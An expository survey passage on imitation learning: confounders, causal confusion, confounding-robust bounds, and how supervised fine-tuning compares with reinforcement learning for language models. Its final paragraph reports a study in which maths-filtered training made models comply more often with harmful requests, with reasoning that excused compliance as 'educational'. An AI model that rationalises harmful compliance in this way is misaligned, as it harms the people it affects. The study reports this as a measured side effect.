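The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when voters' errors are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average voter, though never more than twice as often. Suppose three voters are all right on 70 per cent of questions. On the other 30 per cent, only one is right, and they take equal turns at being that one. Each voter is then wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong 30 per cent.

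*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this problem of shared errors among 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. These models voted directly, while the chess network learned from the votes in training, but shared errors limit both in the same way.

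Abreu and colleagues describe a way around shared errors that depends on who chooses to write about each subject. Suppose a lawyer answers every legal question correctly and every medical question wrongly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, a clone of the combined text scores 90 per cent, even at a temperature of 1. An answer's frequency then indicates its quality, because people write more about what they know. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, the clone would score 50 per cent.

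Abreu and colleagues also study questions that no expert could answer alone. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model trained on both may combine the two facts. The training text supplies each fact, but to combine them the model also has to favour simple rules that join facts over memorising answers one by one.

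## Information the demonstrator had and the dataset lacks

Most methods described so far assume that the recorded state contains everything the demonstrator reacted to. When it does not, a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour can do much worse than the demonstrator, and the recorded outcomes can make the wrong action look better. Statisticians call a missing variable a confounder if it affects both the recorded action and what happens next.

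### A tail light that the drone cannot see

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film a highway from above. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, and a learner uses it to copy a driver's decisions about when to accelerate. But the driver also watches the tail light of the car ahead, which the footage doesn't show.

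A simplified driving example uses variables that are each 0 or 1. Let Z be the traffic as seen from above and L the tail light, with all four combinations equally likely. The driver should accelerate when Z and L are equal and hold back when they differ. The driver always does this and earns a reward of 1 each time.

The light matches Z half the time, whether Z is 0 or 1, so the driver in the footage accelerates in half the cases for each value. A clone therefore learns to accelerate with probability 0.5. It reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly but is right only half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. No policy based only on Z can do better, so neither more footage nor a better algorithm would help.

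This is consistent with the guarantee for cloning, which compares complete trajectories. The driver accelerates only when the light matches the traffic, but the clone also accelerates when they don't match. This difference appears only when we add the light, because the two behave identically in the recorded columns.

A hidden variable that affects only the action does not hurt the clone's performance. If a song on the radio influenced the driver's choices but not the reward, the coin-tossing clone would do as well as the driver.

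### A brake light that predicts braking

A clone can also fail because its input includes a misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

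Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames out of every 200, and the indicator shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the indicator is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it, so it is 99 per cent accurate on the recordings. On the road, a clone following this rule would never start to brake, because the indicator would never come on.

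De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations in two simple control tasks and three Atari games, but gave some of the networks the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. The networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions better on held-out data but scored lower when they played.

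They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one clone saw the car's past positions and the other did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

To find the misleading inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets. They judged the subsets either by the total reward in trial runs or by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the subsets disagreed. Using trial runs, they identified the right inputs in the two control tasks after tens of episodes. Asking the demonstrator also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

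Both methods use information that the demonstrations lack. A standard statistical test on the demonstrations alone failed in one of the control tasks. The misleading input predicted the action about as well as the better of the two real causes. Once the test accounted for the previous state and action, none of the three inputs added much, because the past almost completely determined all three.

### What later work found

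*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the root cause is feedback, the effect of a clone's actions on its own later inputs. The brake light example fits both explanations, because the light does harm only when the clone relies on it and the clone's own braking controls it. The paper's proposed corrections assume that coverage is adequate and that mistakes can be fixed in one step, and it concedes that the second assumption is often very strong.

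Unlike in the tail light example, the data in the brake light example include the correct cause of braking, since the first frame of each braking episode shows a reason to brake while the indicator is still off. *BPP* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give more weight in training to frames where the action changes. Even so, it reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding past ones often makes them worse. Long sequences can contain irrelevant patterns even without past actions.

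Large robot models trained on images and language have the same weakness. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. When the researchers varied the scene, the models failed to keep track of which steps they had completed.

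Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a problem that more data cannot fix. They keep a robot model fixed and add a small module that learns corrections from moments when a human operator takes over. The module's training target is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the module also receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour. They prove that training such a module is equivalent to cloning the operator, provided the module can represent any function of its inputs.

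Their solution is to withhold the model's action from the module. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from the uncorrected robot's 10 per cent to 53 per cent, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding the action. Guo and colleagues call this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Choosing which inputs to copy from

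Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition under which imitation is possible despite hidden variables. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, including the hidden variables and the unrecorded reward. The analyst then deletes the arrows that leave the action. The condition is met if some set of recorded inputs blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

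Including a shared cause blocks the path through it, whereas a path through a shared effect is blocked as long as the analyst leaves that effect out. If a suitable set of inputs exists, a clone that uses exactly those inputs and has unlimited data earns the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee successful imitation. The tail light fails the test because it affects both the action and the reward, and no recorded variable lies between them.

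Adding an input can make a successful clone fail. In a simulation based on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane. This braking depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the driver, and on the weather, which also affected the reward. A clone that ignored the braking matched the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.002, but the difference was 0.294 for a clone that used it.

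Even when no suitable set exists, imitation may be possible if the action affects the reward only through something the log records. Suppose a courier's choice of road matters only through whether the van reaches a depot by noon, which it does on 80 per cent of days. If the diagram and the log show that the van would arrive by noon 90 per cent of the time on one road and 60 per cent on the other, a learner can match the courier by taking the first road with probability (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6), or two thirds. The learner does not need to know whether arriving by noon is good.

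Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the condition to several decisions by working backwards from the last one. An action that the learner cannot copy properly does no harm if later actions remove its effect on the reward.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the idea to long tasks in which simulated bodies walk through mazes. In the ant mazes, a hidden wind affects both the ant's movement and its compass. The learner cannot see which way the ant faces, so the compass looks useful, but its relation to the demonstrator's actions changes with the wind. In the humanoid mazes, tremors disturb a vibration sensor in a similar way. The table gives percentage success rates after the hidden conditions changed.

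| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | Causal SQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Causal SQIL uses the selected inputs and also trains in the environment. It gives the demonstrator's steps a reward of 1 and its own a reward of 0, then applies reinforcement learning, which helps with compounding errors.

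The selected inputs leave out the misleading sensor but add a few past steps, so the comparison changes two things. The added steps probably do not explain the gap, because methods with and without the selection did about equally well before the conditions changed. Testing under the original conditions would therefore not have revealed the problem. The researchers knew the causal diagram because they had built the environments, but an analyst with real recordings would have to justify one.

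### Recovering hidden information from the record

The learner can sometimes infer a variable missing from the dataset from others that were recorded. Kumor and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, which cameras do not record. If the horns depend only on the cars in front, behind and to the side, and cameras show all three, the learner can work out when a horn would sound and copy the driver perfectly. In their model, removing the side camera cuts the learner's reward from 1 to 0.5.

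Past observations can also substitute for a hidden variable if it changes slowly. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies demonstrators who react to a hidden condition one step late, while the learner has only noisy measurements of it. In this setting, the recent history contains information about the condition.

Using history is harder when noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner can see affects both the states and the actions. Suppose the demonstrator's rule is to set the action equal to the state, but random gusts push both by the same amount. If gusts account for half the variance of the state, a straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 1.5 instead of 1, however many records there are.

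An instrumental variable can correct this. It is a recorded quantity that is unrelated to the noise, helps predict the state, and affects the action only through the state. In the example, the part of the state that was predictable before the gust meets these conditions. When that part rises by 1, the action rises by 1 on average, which gives the correct slope.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use older history as the instrument. Let hₜ be the recorded history up to the current state. They look for a policy π that satisfies

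E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

which means that the history from k steps ago must not predict the policy's errors. This works if the noise adds to the demonstrator's intended action and is independent of anything that happened k or more steps earlier. The analyst also has to know k, or an upper limit on it, and the data generally cannot confirm the choice. The researchers warn that the method does not suit every field, especially healthcare, where the effects of hidden variables are often not additive.

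For a deterministic demonstrator, they prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H²(cνε + 2δ).

Here ε is the remaining error in the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c depends on the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of what the demonstrator knew is missing from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ.

The new method was tested on a simulated airline that sets ticket prices. The demonstrator knew about seasonal demand, which the log omitted, but not about the noise added by fluctuating costs. Ordinary behavioral cloning did little better than random, even with access to the history. A method that dealt with the noise but ignored seasonal demand did better, and the new method did best. Its advantage had almost vanished by k = 20, because a history that old reveals little about current demand.

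### Why recording outcomes is not enough

Reward labels do not remove confounding. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. A learner trained on prices and sales without data on holidays may estimate that higher prices increase sales.

The same problem can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose a doctor sees 500 patients with mild illness and 500 with severe illness, and mostly treats the severe ones.

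| Recovered | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Untreated | 320 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Treatment raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 30 to 50 per cent in severe ones. Overall, 70 per cent of patients would recover if everyone were treated and 55 per cent if no one were. But if the log omits severity, only the last column is available. Weighting, a fitted reward model and the doubly robust estimator would then all estimate a recovery rate of 58 per cent for treating everyone and 70 per cent for treating no one.

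An offline learner that relied on these estimates would treat no one, and the recovery rate would fall from the doctor's 64 per cent to 55. A clone, which ignores the recorded outcomes, would do better in this case, because it would treat half the patients at random and 62.5 per cent would recover.

An instrument can help here too. Shao suggests fuel prices for the airline, assuming they affect ticket sales only through ticket prices. Changes in sales caused by fuel prices then show the true effect of charging more.

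### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Without an instrument or the missing variable, an analyst can still calculate a range for the recovery rate if everyone were treated. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 recovered with treatment. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients could have recovered if treated, so the rate is between 29 and 79 per cent. Data from more patients of the same kind would not narrow that range.

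The range shrinks if the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influences the action. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) expresses this limit as a number Γ, the most by which knowing the hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds of an action. The doctor treats half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 4. The table applies the same limit to the example.

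| Assumed Γ | Treat everyone (%) | Treat no one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 58 | 70 |
| 2 | 43.5 to 68.5 | 55 to 77.5 |
| 4 | 36.3 to 73.8 | 43.8 to 81.3 |
| No limit | 29 to 79 | 35 to 85 |
| True value | 70 | 55 |

The two ranges begin to overlap at Γ = 1.4, so even moderate confounding undermines the conclusion that treatment does harm. At Γ = 2, the range for treating everyone excludes the true value. The analyst cannot determine the right Γ from the data and has to judge how much the doctor might have known.

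Kallus and Zhou's method covers tasks that go on indefinitely. They assume that the reward is a known function of the recorded state, so every step has a correct reward label. The value of a new policy is still uncertain because the hidden variable distorts the estimated transitions, so the analyst doesn't know how often the new policy would reach each state. The method searches for all the visitation ratios that fit both the data and Γ, then reports the lowest and highest policy values they allow. With more data, the estimated limits approach the true limits rather than a single value.

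The hidden variable must not depend on past actions. It can be a fixed trait, such as a patient's income, or a fresh draw at each step, such as the wind. Without this restriction, the ranges could become too wide to be useful in long tasks. In a simulated random walk where the true Γ was 3, the range calculated with that value contained the true answer in every version of the environment tested.

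### What each kind of extra information repairs

| Problem | More of the same records | Reward labels | Recording the missing variable | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records to estimate frequencies | Solve it | No help | No help | Help by adding records |
| The brake light predicts braking | Help if they include enough cases where braking starts or stops | Help if they score trial runs | Nothing is missing | Show which inputs to ignore |
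| The learner cannot see the tail light | No help | No help | Solves it if the learner can also see the light when driving | Find the best policy without the light |
| The log omits severity | No help | No help | Solves it | Solve it if treatment is random |
| The goal is unknown | No help | Solve it for the actions tried | No help | Help only if someone scores the results |

The missing tail light and the missing severity data need different fixes because the tasks differ. A learner that copies the driver needs to see the light every time it acts. A hospital estimating the value of treating everyone needs severity only in the log, because that policy treats patients regardless of severity. If a trial had assigned treatment by coin toss, the hospital would not need severity at all, because on average both groups would have the same mix of mild and severe cases.

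Trials can be expensive or unethical, so Kallus and Zhou recommend using their ranges to decide whether to run one or collect more data, not to replace either.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of question, about what an observation implies, what an action would cause, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Researchers can answer the first kind directly from a log and the second by experiment. The third can remain open even after a perfect trial. The hospital would learn that treatment raises the recovery rate from 55 to 70 per cent, but not whether a particular patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it.

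## Demonstrations and rewards in language model training

Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations first, then on rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Both methods can start from the same model and the same questions, so comparing them should show what rewards add. Researchers disagree about the results, partly because many of the experiments used rewards to produce or select the demonstrations.

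### Text as states and tokens as actions

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process without rewards. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the maximum length of the answer. In these terms, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT on long examples of worked reasoning a crucial foundation for models that solve complex problems.

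When a language model writes text, each action adds a token, so the developer knows the transitions in advance, even for tokens that no demonstrator chose. This isn't true for robots or couriers. Unless the model also uses tools or talks to people, the reward is the only part of the process that the developer doesn't know.

Rewards usually come from either a correctness checker or a reward model. A correctness checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. A reward model is a network that predicts how good an answer is, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers.

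### What the reward changes in an update

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The expression ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the model's weights that raises this probability fastest. The two methods move the weights in these directions:

- SFT: the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the demonstrated answers
- Policy gradient: the average of A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own answers.

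The advantage, A, is the answer's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that question. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

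Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. A and C are correct, but the demonstrations contain only A. The table shows how strongly each method pushes each answer's score up or down. The model converts these scores into probabilities.

| Answer | Current probability | SFT on demonstrations | Policy gradient | SFT on the model's own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, demonstrated) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.14 | +0.47 |
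| B (wrong) | 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| C (correct, not demonstrated) | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrated responses, which lowers the probability of all others, both wrong responses and correct ones that no demonstrator wrote. The policy gradient lowers the probability of wrong responses and raises that of correct ones, even if no demonstrator wrote them.

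The last column shows the result when the developer samples answers from the model, deletes the wrong ones and clones the rest. Its values equal those of the policy gradient divided by 0.3, the model's current chance of being right. For a single question, cloning the model's own correct answers therefore initially changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The two methods diverge later if only reinforcement learning keeps sampling and scoring new answers.

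Sampling answers from the model without scoring them does not improve on SFT. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of SPIN, a method that raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers the probability of the model's own answers. When every sampled answer gets the same weight, the lowering term averages to zero, leaving the ordinary SFT update.

A policy gradient can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. If the correct answer has a probability of one in 1,000, eight attempts will include it less than 1 per cent of the time. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), base models struggled to earn any reward, so the researchers gave them ten steps of SFT before starting reinforcement learning.

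### A reward model that adds no information

Many developers train on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. An online method fits a reward model r to these choices, using the same formula as T-REX, and then applies reinforcement learning with r as the reward. An offline method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

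The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the dataset, so it can't add new information about those preferences. Using it to score new answers doesn't add any either, because no person judges those answers. Even so, Swamy and colleagues note that online methods consistently beat offline ones in academic, industry and open-source comparisons.

They first prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods should give the same result. Suppose the available reward functions are exactly those of the form r(y) = log π(y | x), with one for each policy the model can represent. Suppose also that both methods find the exact optimum, and that reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy. The best policy for r is then

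π*(y | x) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), with the sum over all answers y′.

If r is log π, the numerator is π(y | x) and the denominator is 1, so the best policy is π itself. Fitting the reward model amounts to fitting a policy, and reinforcement learning then recovers that policy. This holds regardless of how much preference data there is or what it covers. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the best policies, a similar result holds for the more common setup, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

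They then tested this on summarisation, using the Pythia family of open language models and GPT-4o as the judge. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same preferences. In the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both methods used DPO with the same settings. Online training still did better, by about 10 to 12 percentage points, as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

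The table shows how they tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test or argument | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | The labels come from a reward model trained on the original data | The samples add no information about preferences |
| Offline training strays too far from the starting model | Use the same penalty for straying in both methods | The gap remains |
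| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the online training data by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on summaries from a single model | Online training still improves the offline policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | Compare how well different reward models rank summaries | They do, but they are also better on familiar text, which still needs explaining |

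Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but they favour a sixth explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a few comparisons can teach a reward model that reaching the exit without passing through walls is good, but a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction.

Neural networks often need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule for judging summaries from too little data to determine a good policy. Online reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward, while an offline method searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the online method finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the preferences, if the set of policies is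 rich enough that reinforcement learning loses no information.

This explanation predicts that the online advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, for which online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. Another scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A perfect judge would have to store the references for all prompts, and a model that stored them could output them. Online training did not improve these scores, but further offline training improved them slightly, so they had not reached their ceiling.

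In the ordinary summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy also chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The evidence fits the explanation, but it comes from one task and one family of models. The two-word test also changed more than the difficulty of writing, because GPT-4o supplied both the summaries and the preferences. If the explanation is right, online training benefits from the assumption that a simple rule accounts for people's choices. With unlimited data, that assumption would be unnecessary and the gap should vanish.

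Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found a similar gain without preference data. In one of their tasks, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into lists of actions, and the test commands need longer lists than those in training. The reward was 1 if the output exactly matched the correct list and 0 otherwise, so it used the same correct lists as SFT. GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 11.9 to 18.5 per cent.

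Both models solved about 24 per cent of the commands when given ten attempts at each. Reinforcement learning had mainly made correct outputs more likely to come first, without helping the model solve many new commands. On two other datasets, the wrong answers of SFT models contained more fragments common in the training data. Reinforcement learning also used more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

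### When a checker does add information

An external checker can supply facts that the demonstrations lack. Suppose a developer has 1,000 worked solutions and an answer key for 17,000 other questions. Two models may fit the solutions equally well but answer the other questions differently, and the key shows which answers are right. Running tests can also show whether a program works, even when nobody has written a correct version of it.

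If the answer key covers only the 1,000 demonstrated questions, it may just repeat the final answers in the solutions. The checker then adds only the information that those answers are correct and that the final answer is what matters. This can still be useful because the model can earn credit for reaching the same answer by a different route, while SFT would make that route less likely.

An answer key contains a limited amount of information, no matter how many attempts the checker scores. A reward model can also score unlimited attempts, but its scores can reflect only the preferences it was trained on and the assumptions built into that training.

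### The dispute over memorisation

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, changing the rules or the images after training. Models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome handled the changes, while SFT models kept following the training rules. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on models that had already gone through SFT, which they reported was still necessary to stabilise the format of the answers.

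In October 2025, Lin and colleagues argued that the SFT models failed because their training instructions never varied. They used the same card game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt called the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The researchers then tested the models with prompts that renamed the moves.

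The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved. In the last column, the prompt gave new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a high score means the model ignored the prompt.

| Training | Original puzzles | Letters as move names | Two boxes instead of one | New names in prompt, old names scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98 | 0 | 35 | 93 |
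| SFT on moves, varied names | 91 | 92 | 33 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 57 | 3 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 58 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 36 | 0 |

Varying the names solved the naming problem without any reward. On harder puzzles, SFT also needed demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each move. Reinforcement learning kept an advantage in one case, the card game with five cards, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 37 per cent with reinforcement learning and 23 per cent with the best SFT method.

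The Sokoban comparison is a weak test of what rewards add. With Llama, reinforcement learning solved only 43 per cent of the original puzzles, so that baseline was poor. It also gave the model full reward for matching a search program's move, which is the same information that SFT received. The results cover only two tasks and two models.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues argued that some earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at maths, but its performance on other tasks had improved only slightly or declined. With eight passes, performance on several other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level.

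The table gives the model's final percentage scores for different training data.

| Training data | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Correct answers with full reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same answers without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| A number game with full reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

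The number game contains little mathematical knowledge, so its benefit probably comes from general habits such as checking a result and trying another approach. The model's ability also matters, since the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on the same maths data that helped the larger ones.

The human-written solutions covered the same questions but lowered every score in the table. Some skipped steps, but their style was also different. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that human solutions can differ so much from a model's own reasoning that training on them leads to superficial imitation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing steps.

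Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five maths, coding, science and knowledge benchmarks. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. SFT also had the advantage of training on answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

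### Matching the number of attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on more answers than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In their setup, the model generated eight attempts per question during reinforcement learning, whereas the basic SFT dataset had one answer for each. Training Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions with reinforcement learning raised its average score on 12 other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

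They generated SFT answers with two models: Qwen3-14B, which is larger, and the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had just trained by reinforcement learning. They then built datasets of different sizes:

- One correct answer per question gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the reinforcement-trained model.
- Matching the number of correct attempts that each question received during reinforcement learning gave 39,623 examples.
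- Adding wrong attempts to match the total number gave about 138,000.

Supervised fine-tuning came close to reinforcement learning when it used 39,623 correct answers. It matched reinforcement learning with the largest dataset, but only when the answers came mainly from the reinforcement-trained model.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | Total attempts matched |
|---|---|---|
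| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90 per cent reinforcement-trained, 10 per cent Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The mixture's score of 44.4 is only about one standard error above reinforcement learning's 43.8, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5. These results give stronger support to the claim that SFT can match reinforcement learning than to the claim that it can beat it.

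Hou and colleagues also repeated the 39,623 correct answers three times, which used nearly as much computation as training on the largest dataset, but the model did worse. They suggest that larger datasets help by including more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They used another language model to label the methods and counted 101 methods in the reinforcement-trained model's dataset with one answer per question and 132 in the one with eight.

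It is less clear how much of the ten-point gain reflects better reasoning. Three of the 12 tasks account for about four fifths of it, and scores on five others barely changed or fell slightly. On one of the three, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 per cent, about as well as guessing, and 1.1 per cent after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from better formatting.

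### How rewards entered the demonstrations

The three replies show that SFT can generalise well, but most of their best results used demonstrations that rewards had helped to create.

| Experiment | Who wrote the answers | How rewards affected the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same task | The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and discarded the wrong ones |
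| Ren and colleagues, main dataset | Qwen3-32B | A checker removed answers with the wrong final result |
| Hou and colleagues, best results | Mostly the reinforcement-trained model | A checker sorted the answers, and the training run set how many of each kind to include |

In Hou and colleagues' study, the reinforcement learning run also showed which questions the model could solve. Keeping only those questions reduced the one-answer dataset to about 10,000 examples, yet general reasoning improved. A developer who had only the original questions would not have known which to drop.

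*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap. According to Hou and colleagues, the paper attributes the gap to reinforcement learning's implicit preference for questions of medium difficulty. GRPO has this preference because every attempt at a question gets an advantage of zero if the model always or never answers it correctly.

However, the final answers do not all have to be right. About 71 per cent of the examples in the largest dataset were wrong attempts, which SFT copied in full, yet adding them improved general reasoning. One language model rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of a sample, and another did so in 82 per cent. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with correct ones only changed the score from 43.7 to 43.4.

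The source of the answers had a much larger effect. With the same numbers of right and wrong attempts, answers from the reinforcement-trained model led to a score 7 points higher than answers from Qwen3-14B. Rewards had also shaped the reinforcement-trained model's wrong answers, so including them did not make the dataset free of reward information.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because the reinforcement-trained model is closer to the model being trained, which could make its answers easier to learn from. Their comparison cannot separate this from the effect of the rewards. Training on the base model's own unfiltered answers would not help, because SFT on them would, on average, leave the model unchanged. A better test would use the base model's own correct answers, which are equally close but need only a checker to select them.

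Filtering passes on information only about the qualities that the checker measures. Ren and colleagues selected answers for mathematical correctness and found that their models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models often justified complying in their reasoning, for example by calling the answer educational. Such justifications appeared in 6 per cent of the base model's responses, 31 per cent after training on the answers without reasoning, and 67 per cent after training on the same answers with full reasoning. Stricter checking of the maths would not have revealed the problem, because it would not have tested how the trained models responded to harmful requests.
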